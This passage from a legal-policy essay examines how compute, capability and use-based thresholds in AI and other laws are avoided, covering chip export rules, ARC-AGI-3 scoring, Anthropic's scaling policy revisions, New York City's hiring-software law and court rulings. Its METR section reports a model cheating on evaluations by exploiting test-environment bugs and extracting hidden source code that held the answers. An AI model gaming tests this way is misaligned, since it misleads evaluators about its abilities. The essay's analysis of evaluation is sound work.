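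Some of the delay led to better drafting. The Bureau received 43 sets of comments on the 2022 rule and consulted its technical advisory committees extensively about the new limits. Rental took the longest to address, perhaps because the Bureau had to regulate a service as well as a product and doubted its authority to do so.

### Chips and models

The A800 and H800 show that a rule that applies only when two thresholds are both met is easy to avoid if the regulated company can easily stay below one of them. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a compute threshold with a cost threshold, so a developer that kept its costs below $100 million would have been outside the law however much computation it used. The H20 shows that a product can improve in a respect that the law does not measure, and the same could happen under training thresholds.

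The comparison is weaker for detection. A chip's specification is public and, for most purposes, fixed. Nvidia has to tell customers how fast a chip is, officials can compare that figure with the rule, and anyone can buy a chip and test it, so nobody had to uncover the A800 or H800. The total computation used in a training run is usually secret and can still grow after the model's release. A developer could shorten a run to stay below a threshold without outsiders noticing, so a regulator might take much longer than 13 months to discover the problem.

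A developer can also adapt to a new limit faster than Nvidia could, because it can change its training plan during the run, whereas Nvidia had to design and manufacture a new chip each time. But a chip that has reached its buyer is largely beyond the exporter's control, while a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can still test, restrict or withdraw it after a legislature lowers the threshold. That advantage disappears once the developer has published the model's parameters for download.

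## Thresholds based on what a system can do or how it is used

Lawmakers care about training compute and chip speed because of what people can do with the resulting models. A law could instead base its threshold on an ability, such as doing weeks of software work unaided, or on a use, such as screening job applicants. A model distilled from a larger one would then be subject to the same requirements as a model trained from scratch if it had the same ability or use. The proposal to limit embryo models by the features that cause concern rests on the same idea. Regulators and companies have tried both approaches for AI, and each has had its own problems.

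### Capability thresholds in law and company policy

The EU's AI Act already contains a capability threshold, "high-impact capabilities", and compute only creates a presumption that a model meets it. The Act defines these capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the field advances, and better algorithms do not weaken it as they weaken a fixed compute threshold. To apply it, however, officials have to measure both the model in question and the strongest current models in comparable ways.

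Identifying high-impact capabilities is difficult enough that the Commission's research service published separate studies on how to do it and on what safety benchmarks can contribute. According to the editors' note to the series, printed with the study by Erben and colleagues, many of these problems still have no widely accepted solution. Erben and colleagues considered compute the best available proxy before a model's release.

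Developers have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In these policies, companies typically promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

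### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by the games' designers, ARC Prize, reports that the model's best score was 62.7 per cent under one of two test set-ups and 99.9 per cent under the other.

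The Standard set-up gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. Astra's features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000 and the one that scored 62.7 per cent cost about $26,000, so extra spending does not explain the higher score.

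The amount of reasoning the tester allowed also affected the score, but only in one set-up. Under the Standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it never scored below 96.7 per cent, even with the reasoning setting at "none". A law that named this test and a pass mark would also have to name the set-up and the effort level, because those details could decide whether the model was covered.

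ARC Prize regards the two set-ups as suited to different questions, which seems right. The Standard set-up compares models on equal terms, as the EU's definition requires. The Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would get, so it is more useful to a lawmaker who wants to know what people could do with the model. Comparing a score from one set-up with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated beside 7.8 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the Standard set-up. The Next Web had printed the same comparison itself. On the Standard set-up, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent.

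OpenAI had a commercial reason to dispute the lower figure, since developers benefit from high scores on tests like this. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how the company tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing long conversations. If the same score brought legal duties, a developer would have reason to argue for testing without those settings.

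### How to score a model that cheats

The second case concerns how answers are marked. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

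METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The table compares the results from both cases with two thresholds invented for illustration: 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and a time horizon of 50 hours.

| Model and measure | Set-up or scoring method | Result | Above the illustrative threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Standard, maximum effort | 62.7% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | Provider Adapter, high effort | 99.9% | Yes |
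| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Attempts with cheating left out | 71 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |

The margins of error are also very wide. For the first method, METR's usual one, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval then ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

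How to score cheating depends on which ability the threshold is meant to capture. For a threshold about automating research, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because a model that steals an answer has not shown that it could do the work. If the lawmaker is worried about hacking, breaking into a test's hidden files is some evidence of that ability, and counting it as failure would discard the evidence. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so the tester can influence the result before it is scored.

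METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust, but it still had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It concluded that the model had not, based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be correct, but it relied on expert judgment of mixed evidence. In Kaplow's terms, METR had to apply a threshold that looks like a rule as if it were a standard.

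METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. It also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information.

### Tests that arrive late or wear out

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, but can test capabilities only once there is a model to test. A capability threshold therefore cannot by itself make a developer take precautions before or during training. The developer may also already be using the model internally when the test results arrive.

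The most informative tests can be the slowest. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models pass most of the tests for biological risks that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. A regulator that waited for firm evidence would usually be assessing a model that had already been superseded.

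Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 under the Standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 per cent about two months after METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly full marks with its own memory features. ARC Prize is already considering what the next test should measure. METR also has few tasks long enough to test the most capable models. The Decoder reported that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

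How much this matters again depends on the law's purpose. If a law sets a fixed pass mark because an ability is dangerous, models that far exceed it remain covered. The problem is greater for the EU's relative definition, because a test cannot identify the most advanced model when all the leading ones score close to 100 per cent.

A test may also understate what a model can do.

### A threshold that its owner can rewrite

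Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed several parts of the company's earlier scheme. Previous versions described a series of AI Safety Levels, each with safeguards that had to be in place before a model reached the matching level of ability. Anthropic had activated the third level in May 2025 and left the later ones largely undefined.

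| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause development and deployment | No commitment to pause |
| Strongest future safeguards | Anthropic's own commitments, subject to an exception if competitors did less | Mostly recommendations for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
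| What follows at that threshold | A written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Pursuit of the relevant goals in a published safety roadmap |
| Regular public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic's old policy had two levels for AI research. The new policy removes the lower one and defines the research threshold the way Anthropic had previously measured the higher one. This raises the point at which the policy first requires anything new for this risk. A model that could do an entry-level researcher's job would have triggered the written case under the old policy, but now it triggers nothing unless it also speeds up progress as much as the new definition requires.

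Anthropic says it revised the policy partly because preset capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and this uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. It adds that governments had moved slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards the higher levels seemed to call for, such as protection against theft by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. It could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but says this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

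Another reason, more important for anyone drafting a threshold, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because, as Williams and Freund explain, this would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause. When the tests are ambiguous, a company can resolve a real doubt in its own favour without lying. It has then only made a judgement, and has not evaded the law as it would by reporting a false compute figure. Anthropic says that it applied the safeguards in doubtful cases, so it did not always act on the incentive. But nobody can be sure that it would have been as cautious at a level that required a pause.

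Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Williams and Freund at first worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks and that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. Their view improved as they studied the text. They had never thought a pause likely, and a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The first version limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", and the second widened it considerably. Anthropic also kept all the safeguards it already had, and the new risk reports cover some models that only its staff can use.

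Williams and Freund conclude that it is better for the company to admit a constraint than to retain a promise it would not honour. That is persuasive as a judgement of Anthropic's honesty, but much less comforting to someone who relied on the promise, because it implies that the threshold would not have held when it mattered. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

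Anthropic issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) then followed 3.0 after five weeks, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. A policy needs updates to stay current, so frequent revision is not a fault in itself. But a company can change its threshold alone, whereas a legislature has to do so in public and usually has to consult the people affected.

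Public law could have the same weakness. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and it uses a separate document to meet those requirements. If a law lets developers define the thresholds, a developer can lawfully change what triggers its own obligations without adopting a new training method.

### Hiring software in New York City

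A trigger based on use avoids the need to measure what a system can do. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in late 2021 and effective from 5 July 2023, applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year by comparing how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the software.

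The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives this phrase a precise meaning. The tool's output, such as a score or ranking, must play one of these roles:

- the employer relies on it alone
- the employer gives it more weight than any other single criterion
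- the employer uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person

Suppose two employers buy the same program. One gives the program's score 40 per cent of the weight in a decision and gives the interview and work experience 30 per cent each. The law applies to that employer because the score has more weight than any other factor. It does not apply to the other, which gives the score 30 per cent and the interview and work experience 35 per cent each. An employer that gives the score and the interview half the weight each is also outside the law. British companies used the same gap between half and more than half to keep orphan subsidiaries out of their accounts.

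Using the tool only at an early stage does not exempt an employer. The department gives the example of a program that screens CVs before any interview, for which it requires an audit. But many employers never assign numerical weights, and a recruiter who has seen a score of 92 may be influenced by it without recording that. In practice, coverage depends on how the employer describes its own decisions, so applicants screened by the same software at two companies can have different rights.

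The rule also has a technical trigger, since it covers only methods in which a computer at least partly determines the inputs or their importance to improve accuracy. A scoring formula that a manager wrote by hand seems to be outside the law, even if its results are just as biased and the employer relies on it alone.

### What 391 employers published

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how the law worked from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents from 391 employers. The researchers had drawn the employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes searching each company's website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask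 about anything missed.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The study does not claim that disobedience was widespread, although the numbers make it look that way. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, or may have concluded that its use falls outside the definition. It may have sent notices by email, which the law permits and which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Other explanations involve, or probably involve, a breach. The employer may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor while using the tool, may have an audit that it has decided not to publish, or may have posted the documents where nobody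 would find them.

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart without knowing what happens inside the company. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing document shows neither compliance nor a breach. They could count the employers that complied but could not calculate a compliance rate, because they did not know how many employers the law covered.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not the kind the law regulates. Others announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law can also cover a tool that outweighs every other criterion. The sample leans towards professional jobs, and 26 replies are too few to represent the city's employers.

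Employers had a strong reason to stay outside the law's scope. The law does not forbid biased tools, but a published audit that shows bias could help someone sue under federal law. A federal lawsuit can cost much more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year of one continuing violation. Under a common rule of thumb, a result is suspicious if a group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the rate for the most selected group. Only nine of the 386 comparisons in the audits the researchers found were below that level. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market would fail this test and that some clients had paid for audits and then kept them private. The published audits may give far too favourable a picture, although the data are not enough to prove it.

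The law may still have changed some behaviour for the better. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City. Giving a score less weight is also something the law was presumably meant to encourage, but outsiders can't tell an employer that has done this from one that has only rewritten its description of the process.

*Null Compliance* recommends tying the law to the purpose of the system. The law would then cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result and however the developer built the tool. This would remove the technical trigger and end arguments about how much weight the employer gives the score. It would also require audits of scores that nobody looks at, and employers would lose a reason to rely on the software less. These drawbacks seem acceptable because the duty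 is to audit and disclose, but they might not be if the law banned the tools. A vendor could still replace the score with a written description of each candidate, and it is unclear whether the law would cover that.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

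The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of whoever conducted them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

That comparison shows how poor the city's checks were, but it provides little evidence about avoidance. All 32 companies were listed because they had published bias audits, so they had already accepted that the law applied to them, or at least that it might. Neither review could show how many other companies had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them.

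The city does not seem likely to find out soon. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. According to Timko and Schmidt, the city replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. The lack of evidence is a weak reason, because candidates who do not know about a tool cannot complain about it. The auditors found that the law allows the city to investigate on its own initiative, whereas *Null Compliance* had said that the law gives the department no such powers. If the auditors are right, the city could do more without a change in the law.

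### Old failures and new ones

Thresholds based on ability or use address the most direct way around a compute threshold, which is to reach the same ability with less training compute that counts toward the threshold. Several other failures remain in a different form.

| Problem | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small change alters coverage | Training stops just below the line | The tester changes the set-up or the scoring | The employer lowers the score's weight |
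| Technology moves on | The same ability needs less compute | Leading models reach the top of the test | Software may influence people without producing a score |
| The regulator depends on the regulated firm | For the compute figure | For access to the model and its settings | For an account of how people made decisions |
| When anyone can apply it | Before training, from an estimate | After there is a model to test | Once an employer uses the tool |

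Late results are a new problem, and so is how widely honest measurements can differ. The EU allows a 30 per cent error in compute estimates, while METR's highest figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times its lowest. A company's power to rewrite its own threshold is also new, but it exists because the company sets the threshold itself. A company that promised to act at 10^26 operations could change that number just as easily.

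The problem with Local Law 144 is the hardest to detect. The law's application depends on how much a score influenced a recruiter, which may never have been recorded, so even an inspector with full access to the company might not be able to establish whether the law applied. A compute total, by contrast, is a physical quantity that an inspector with enough access could reconstruct from chips and records.

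## Whether a court will close the gap

An inspector may know what a doctor or developer did and still be unsure whether the law covers it. If the parties disagree, a court has to decide whether wording written for one method also covers another.

### A drug that came after the Abortion Act

The Abortion Act 1967 protected people from prosecution "when a pregnancy is terminated by a registered medical practitioner", if two doctors agreed there were grounds for it. The methods at the time were surgical, so a doctor carried them out. In 1971 doctors first reported a method that used a drug, prostaglandin, to start contractions. A doctor inserted one tube into the womb and another into a vein. A nurse then connected the drugs, started the flow and adjusted it on the doctor's written instructions. The process took 18 hours on average, and the doctor was on call but usually not in the room.

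The Royal College of Nursing feared that its members were committing a crime, so it asked the courts to declare that a government circular approving the practice was wrong. In *Royal College of Nursing of the United Kingdom v. Department of Health* (1981), the House of Lords ruled against the College by three votes to two. Five of the nine judges who heard the case at its various stages thought the practice unlawful, but only two of them sat in the House of Lords.

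Lord Diplock, in the majority, said the Act aimed to widen the grounds for abortion and to ensure that it was done skilfully and hygienically. Because the Act normally required treatment in a hospital or an approved clinic, he inferred that Parliament expected staff to work as a team. He held that it was enough for a doctor to prescribe the treatment and remain in charge throughout. He read "terminated" as covering the whole treatment, partly because everyone involved would otherwise be guilty in the 1 to 2 per cent of cases where it failed. Lord Edmund-Davies, dissenting, called the government's reading "redrafting with a vengeance".

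Lord Wilberforce also dissented. In 2003 the Lords used a test from his opinion to bring cloned embryos within the 1990 Act. Under that test, a court can extend an Act to new facts if they are of the same kind as the old ones or if a clear purpose requires the extension. He added that courts should be less willing to extend an Act that was meant to be restrictive, and much less willing when the new facts are "different in kind or dimension". He thought both warnings applied, because Parliament had legislated cautiously on a divisive subject and letting nurses carry out the decisive steps was a new dimension. Four other Acts, three of them older, expressly covered people acting on a doctor's directions, so Parliament could have included nurses if it had wanted to.

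The test therefore does not predict a result by itself. Its author thought it excluded the nurses, and later judges used it to include cloned embryos. The result depends heavily on how broadly a judge describes the law's purpose. If Parliament wanted doctors to perform abortions, the nurses were outside the Act, but if it wanted abortions to be safe and under medical control, the Act covered them.

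Whether a broad reading reduces or increases criminal liability also matters. A broad reading of the Abortion Act protected people from prosecution, and Lord Keith admitted some relief at not having to declare large numbers of doctors and nurses guilty. But in the cloning case, a broad reading of "embryo" made more conduct criminal.

### Eggs that divide without sperm

A 1998 EU directive bans patents on "uses of human embryos for industrial or commercial purposes", but does not define an embryo. Oliver Brüstle held a German patent on immature nerve cells that were made from embryonic stem cells and might help to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. After Greenpeace challenged the patent, a German court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether "human embryo" included an unfertilised egg that had undergone cell nuclear replacement or been made to divide by parthenogenesis, in which a chemical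 or electrical stimulus replaces sperm.

In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V.* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that "human embryo" in the EU's biotechnology directive included both unfertilised eggs given the nucleus of a mature human cell and unfertilised eggs stimulated to divide. It reasoned that the directive's references to human dignity showed that the term had a wide meaning, and that these eggs could begin the development of a human being just as a fertilised egg can. The Court dealt with the question about cloning, which three British courts had considered, in one paragraph. The directive's text was easier to apply to cloning because its exclusion of embryo uses from patentability did not mention fertilisation.

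The Court also considered a patent whose claims do not mention the use of embryos. Brüstle's method started from stem cells, and obtaining such cells meant destroying an embryo. The Court held that this excluded the patent, even if the destruction happened long before anyone used the invention, because otherwise an applicant could avoid the exclusion "by skilful drafting of the claim".

The Court returned to parthenogenesis three years later, in *International Stem Cell Corporation v Comptroller General of Patents* (2014). The UK's patent office had relied on the Brüstle ruling to refuse two applications by an American company. The company replied that its eggs could never become a human being because they lacked the father's DNA, which an embryo needs to form its supporting tissues, and had been shown to develop for only about five days. Everyone who submitted written observations agreed,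 whereas the Court explained that the observations in the earlier case had indicated the opposite. It now required an unfertilised egg to have "the inherent capacity of developing into a human being" and left the national court to decide whether these eggs had it. Minssen and Nordberg call this a crucial limitation of the earlier ruling.

The Court had refined its test, but the outcome for parthenogenesis changed mainly because the scientific evidence was different. Any functional definition carries the risk that a court will apply it correctly to mistaken facts, and that the ruling will stand for years before someone brings another case.

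The company had also amended its applications to exclude any further genetic manipulation that might let the eggs develop fully. This made its case much stronger than that of an applicant who merely leaves the destruction of an embryo out of the claim, because the company had given up what concerned the legislature. Both rulings apply only to patents, so they do not decide whether a laboratory may create these eggs.

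### A one-word exemption for plants

Technological change can also make an exemption too wide. The EU's 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) covers organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. An annex exempts organisms produced by "mutagenesis", meaning the creation of mutations without, in principle, inserting foreign DNA. Before 2001, breeders did this by exposing plants to radiation or chemicals, which caused random mutations. Gene editing later let breeders produce a mutation at a chosen place in the DNA. Scientists would ordinarily call that mutagenesis too, so the exemption seemed to cover it.

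Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight associations objected that growers could use new herbicide-resistant plants without the checks required for GMOs. In *Confédération paysanne v Premier ministre* (2018), the Court of Justice accepted most of their argument. It held that the exemption covered only methods that breeders had conventionally used in a number of applications and that had a long safety record. Plants made by methods that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 were therefore subject to the full GMO rules. The Court took these conditions from the directive's preamble, since they do not appear in the exemption itself. It read the exemption strictly because it departed from the general rule, and it gave weight to the directive's precautionary aim. The national court had told it that gene editing might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene.

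The legislature took much longer to respond. According to Bocken (2021), the Council of the EU asked the Commission in November 2019 for a study and, if appropriate, a proposal. The Commission proposed new rules in 2023 and gives 17 June 2026 as the date of their adoption. They will apply from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the judgment. Until then, the GMO rules continue to cover these plants.

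The rules in the new regulation depend mainly on the finished plant. WAM's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* (2026) describes two classes. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will be treated like conventional plants once the authorities verify this. Plants with more extensive changes still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides cannot enter the lighter class, so the legislature kept strict rules for the kind of plant that prompted the case while relaxing them for many others.

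The Court could not have done this, because it could decide only whether the exemption applied and could not create a lighter set of duties. A regulator that wins such a case may have to apply rules that are much too strict for the new method until the legislature acts. The new regulation still has technical triggers, since it covers only plants made by targeted mutagenesis or by cisgenesis, which adds genetic material from the same plant or one it could be crossed with.

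### When judges keep to the words

None of these cases was a prosecution. When a law carries a criminal penalty, British courts are reluctant to resolve a real doubt about its meaning against the accused, and American courts apply a similar principle, the rule of lenity. Both exist mainly to give people fair notice of what the law forbids. They help a defendant only if the court finds the wording doubtful, and judges who think the law's purpose is clear often do not. German law is stricter and limits courts to the possible meaning of the words, though the Bavarian court in the frozen-egg case still read "fertilise" broadly.

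Regulatory fines raise the same concern in a weaker form. Since *Könecke*, a 1984 case about agricultural aid, the Court of Justice has required even a non-criminal penalty to have a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

Arguing from a law's purpose is harder in the US Supreme Court. Most of its current members are textualists, who ask what a statute's words meant when the legislature passed it and give little weight to aims that the words do not express. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court applied this approach to a technical definition. Federal law restricts machine guns, defined as weapons that automatically fire more than one shot "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock is an accessory that uses a rifle's recoil to bump the trigger repeatedly against the shooter's finger, so that the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun. The federal firearms agency classed bump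 stocks as machine guns after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, because the trigger still has to function once for every shot. The reasoning is close to Mr Justice Crane's on cloned embryos, since in both cases the same result came about without the event named in the law.

Textualism does not always produce a narrow reading. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Court upheld a rule that treated some kits of gun parts as firearms. The statute covered weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire, and those words fitted a kit that a buyer could quickly assemble. If the legislature has described what a thing can do, a textualist judge can apply the description to something new.

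A federal agency also can no longer close a gap simply by adopting a plausible reading of unclear words. For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may still consider the agency's view, and Congress can still give an agency discretion over a particular question.

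*Loper Bright* has limited bearing on the AI rules discussed so far. It interprets the Administrative Procedure Act, from which Congress has largely exempted export controls, so a challenge to the new rule on remote access to chips would have to rest on other legal grounds. It also does not bind state courts interpreting state laws such as California's.

### How a court might read a compute threshold

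It is not clear whether any court has ruled on a compute threshold. Disputes have had little time to arise, since California's law and the European Commission's power to fine model providers both took effect in 2026. Any prediction of how judges would approach such a threshold therefore rests on how they have treated other technical triggers.

The EU's threshold applies to "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training", where "its" refers to the model. A court may have to decide whether training includes work done after release, whether computation that produced discarded data was "used", and whether "its" excludes the training of another model. Judging by its past decisions, the Court of Justice would look at the Act's purpose and preamble. It might also read the exclusion for research and prototyping models narrowly, as it read the exemption for mutagenesis. That would weaken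 a developer's claim that a teacher model kept inside the company is only a development tool.

A court can't reinterpret the number in the same way. It can decide that another 2 × 10^24 FLOP belongs in a model's total, and so bring the model over the threshold, but it can hardly hold that a total of 9 × 10^24 is "greater than 10^25". The judges in the biological cases interpreted "terminated" and "human embryo" generously, but none of them changed a figure. A developer that relied on the published number would also have a very strong claim to fair notice.

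So litigation may settle what counts towards a threshold, but it cannot correct drift between the threshold and the danger it is meant to track. If better algorithms let a developer reach a dangerous ability with 10^24 FLOP, and the developer has counted every operation, a court would have nothing left to interpret. The same is true of model expansion and of reasoning training that uses little compute.

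Deliberate avoidance is a partial exception in the EU. The Court of Justice has developed a general doctrine of abuse, largely in cases about tax and farm subsidies. Under this doctrine, a firm cannot rely on an artificial arrangement whose essential aim is to gain an advantage that defeats the purpose of the rules. A court might use it against a developer that divided one training run between two companies solely to stay below the compute threshold. It would be of little use against a developer that stopped training early, because that model really did use less compute.

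The threshold is also less decisive in the EU, where the Commission can designate a model below it as having systemic risk. A dispute over that designation would be about the model's abilities and impact. California's law includes no equivalent power, so coverage there depends on whether a model crosses the threshold.

### One distilled model under two laws

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only inside the company. The developer then trains a smaller student model for sale, using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher generates private training text for the student, and the developer keeps half and discards the rest. Generating each half takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's total compute depends on how much of this work a court includes. Each row of the table adds one item to the row above.

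| What the court includes | Student's total | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 8 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Text that the student learned from | 9.5 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Text that the developer discarded | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The Commission's guidelines count discarded synthetic data, so the third row applies in the EU. The provider could argue in court that discarded text was not "used for its training" because the model was never trained on it. The Commission would probably win, since generating many samples and keeping the best is one way to make good training data, and the preamble counts generating the data as an activity in its own right. But the student exceeds the threshold by only a tenth, so the court might decide the case on the accuracy of the estimate rather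 than the meaning of the Act.

The guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice, so it could go on to the fourth row, but Brüstle supports that step less than it first appears to. In that case the Court looked back to the destruction of an embryo long before the invention was used, and that destruction was itself an affront to the dignity that the patent rule protected. The AI Act is concerned with what the new model can do, and the teacher's compute is only indirect evidence of that. It would also be unfair to fine a provider for leaving out something the Commission had told it to leave out.

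In California, only the fourth row brings the student within the law. Under the statute, the total includes the original training run and later modifications of an earlier model. The state's attorney general, who enforces the law through civil penalties, could argue that the word "include" leaves the list open and that a student is in substance a modified copy of its teacher. A court that followed the text closely would probably reject this argument, because the developer did not modify the teacher but trained a separate model.

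The developer could add an argument like Lord Wilberforce's about the four other Acts. New York's legislature expressly included distilled models in the first version of its AI law, so lawmakers know how to cover them. This is weak evidence of what California's legislature meant, but it would be stronger in New York, which later replaced most of its definitions with California's.

The developer would still have duties under California's law because it trained the teacher, which is above the threshold, even though the student is outside the law. If a different company had trained the student on text bought from the teacher's owner, that company would probably have no duties under the law. In the EU, the student is likely covered, but the teacher may not be, because nobody has placed it on the market.

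## Drafting a trigger that survives new methods

A court can decide what counts towards a threshold but cannot change the threshold itself, so a legislature that expects new methods has to provide for them in the statute. Drafters have used or proposed eight ways to do this, and each makes the law less certain, broader or harder to administer.

### Describing the result instead of the method

The simplest fix is to name the result and leave the method open. The UK Parliament did this in 2008 with the words "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo". Australia had already done it in 2002, with a definition that didn't require an egg.

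The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, used the same kind of clause for AI. It defined a "posttraining modification" as a change to a model's capabilities "by any means, including, but not limited to" more training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. A technique invented after 2024 would have counted if it changed what the model could do. The words "not limited to" matter because courts often read a general phrase as covering only things like the examples beside it.

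But this definition told developers what their safety tests had to allow for, while the bill's coverage still depended on training compute. Open wording fixes only the provision that contains it. The same problem arose when the British courts brought cloned embryos within the 1990 Act but left the time limit running from the mixing of gametes.

Someone also has to establish that the result has occurred. This is easy for an embryo grown from an egg, but hard for an AI ability that appears in one test set-up and not another. A drafter who widens a definition should check the duties attached to it, as Australia's experience with embryo models shows.

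### Joining triggers with "or"

Nvidia could sell the A800 because the 2022 chip rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, and the A800 met just one. If a law joins its conditions with "or", a company can avoid it only by staying below every threshold.

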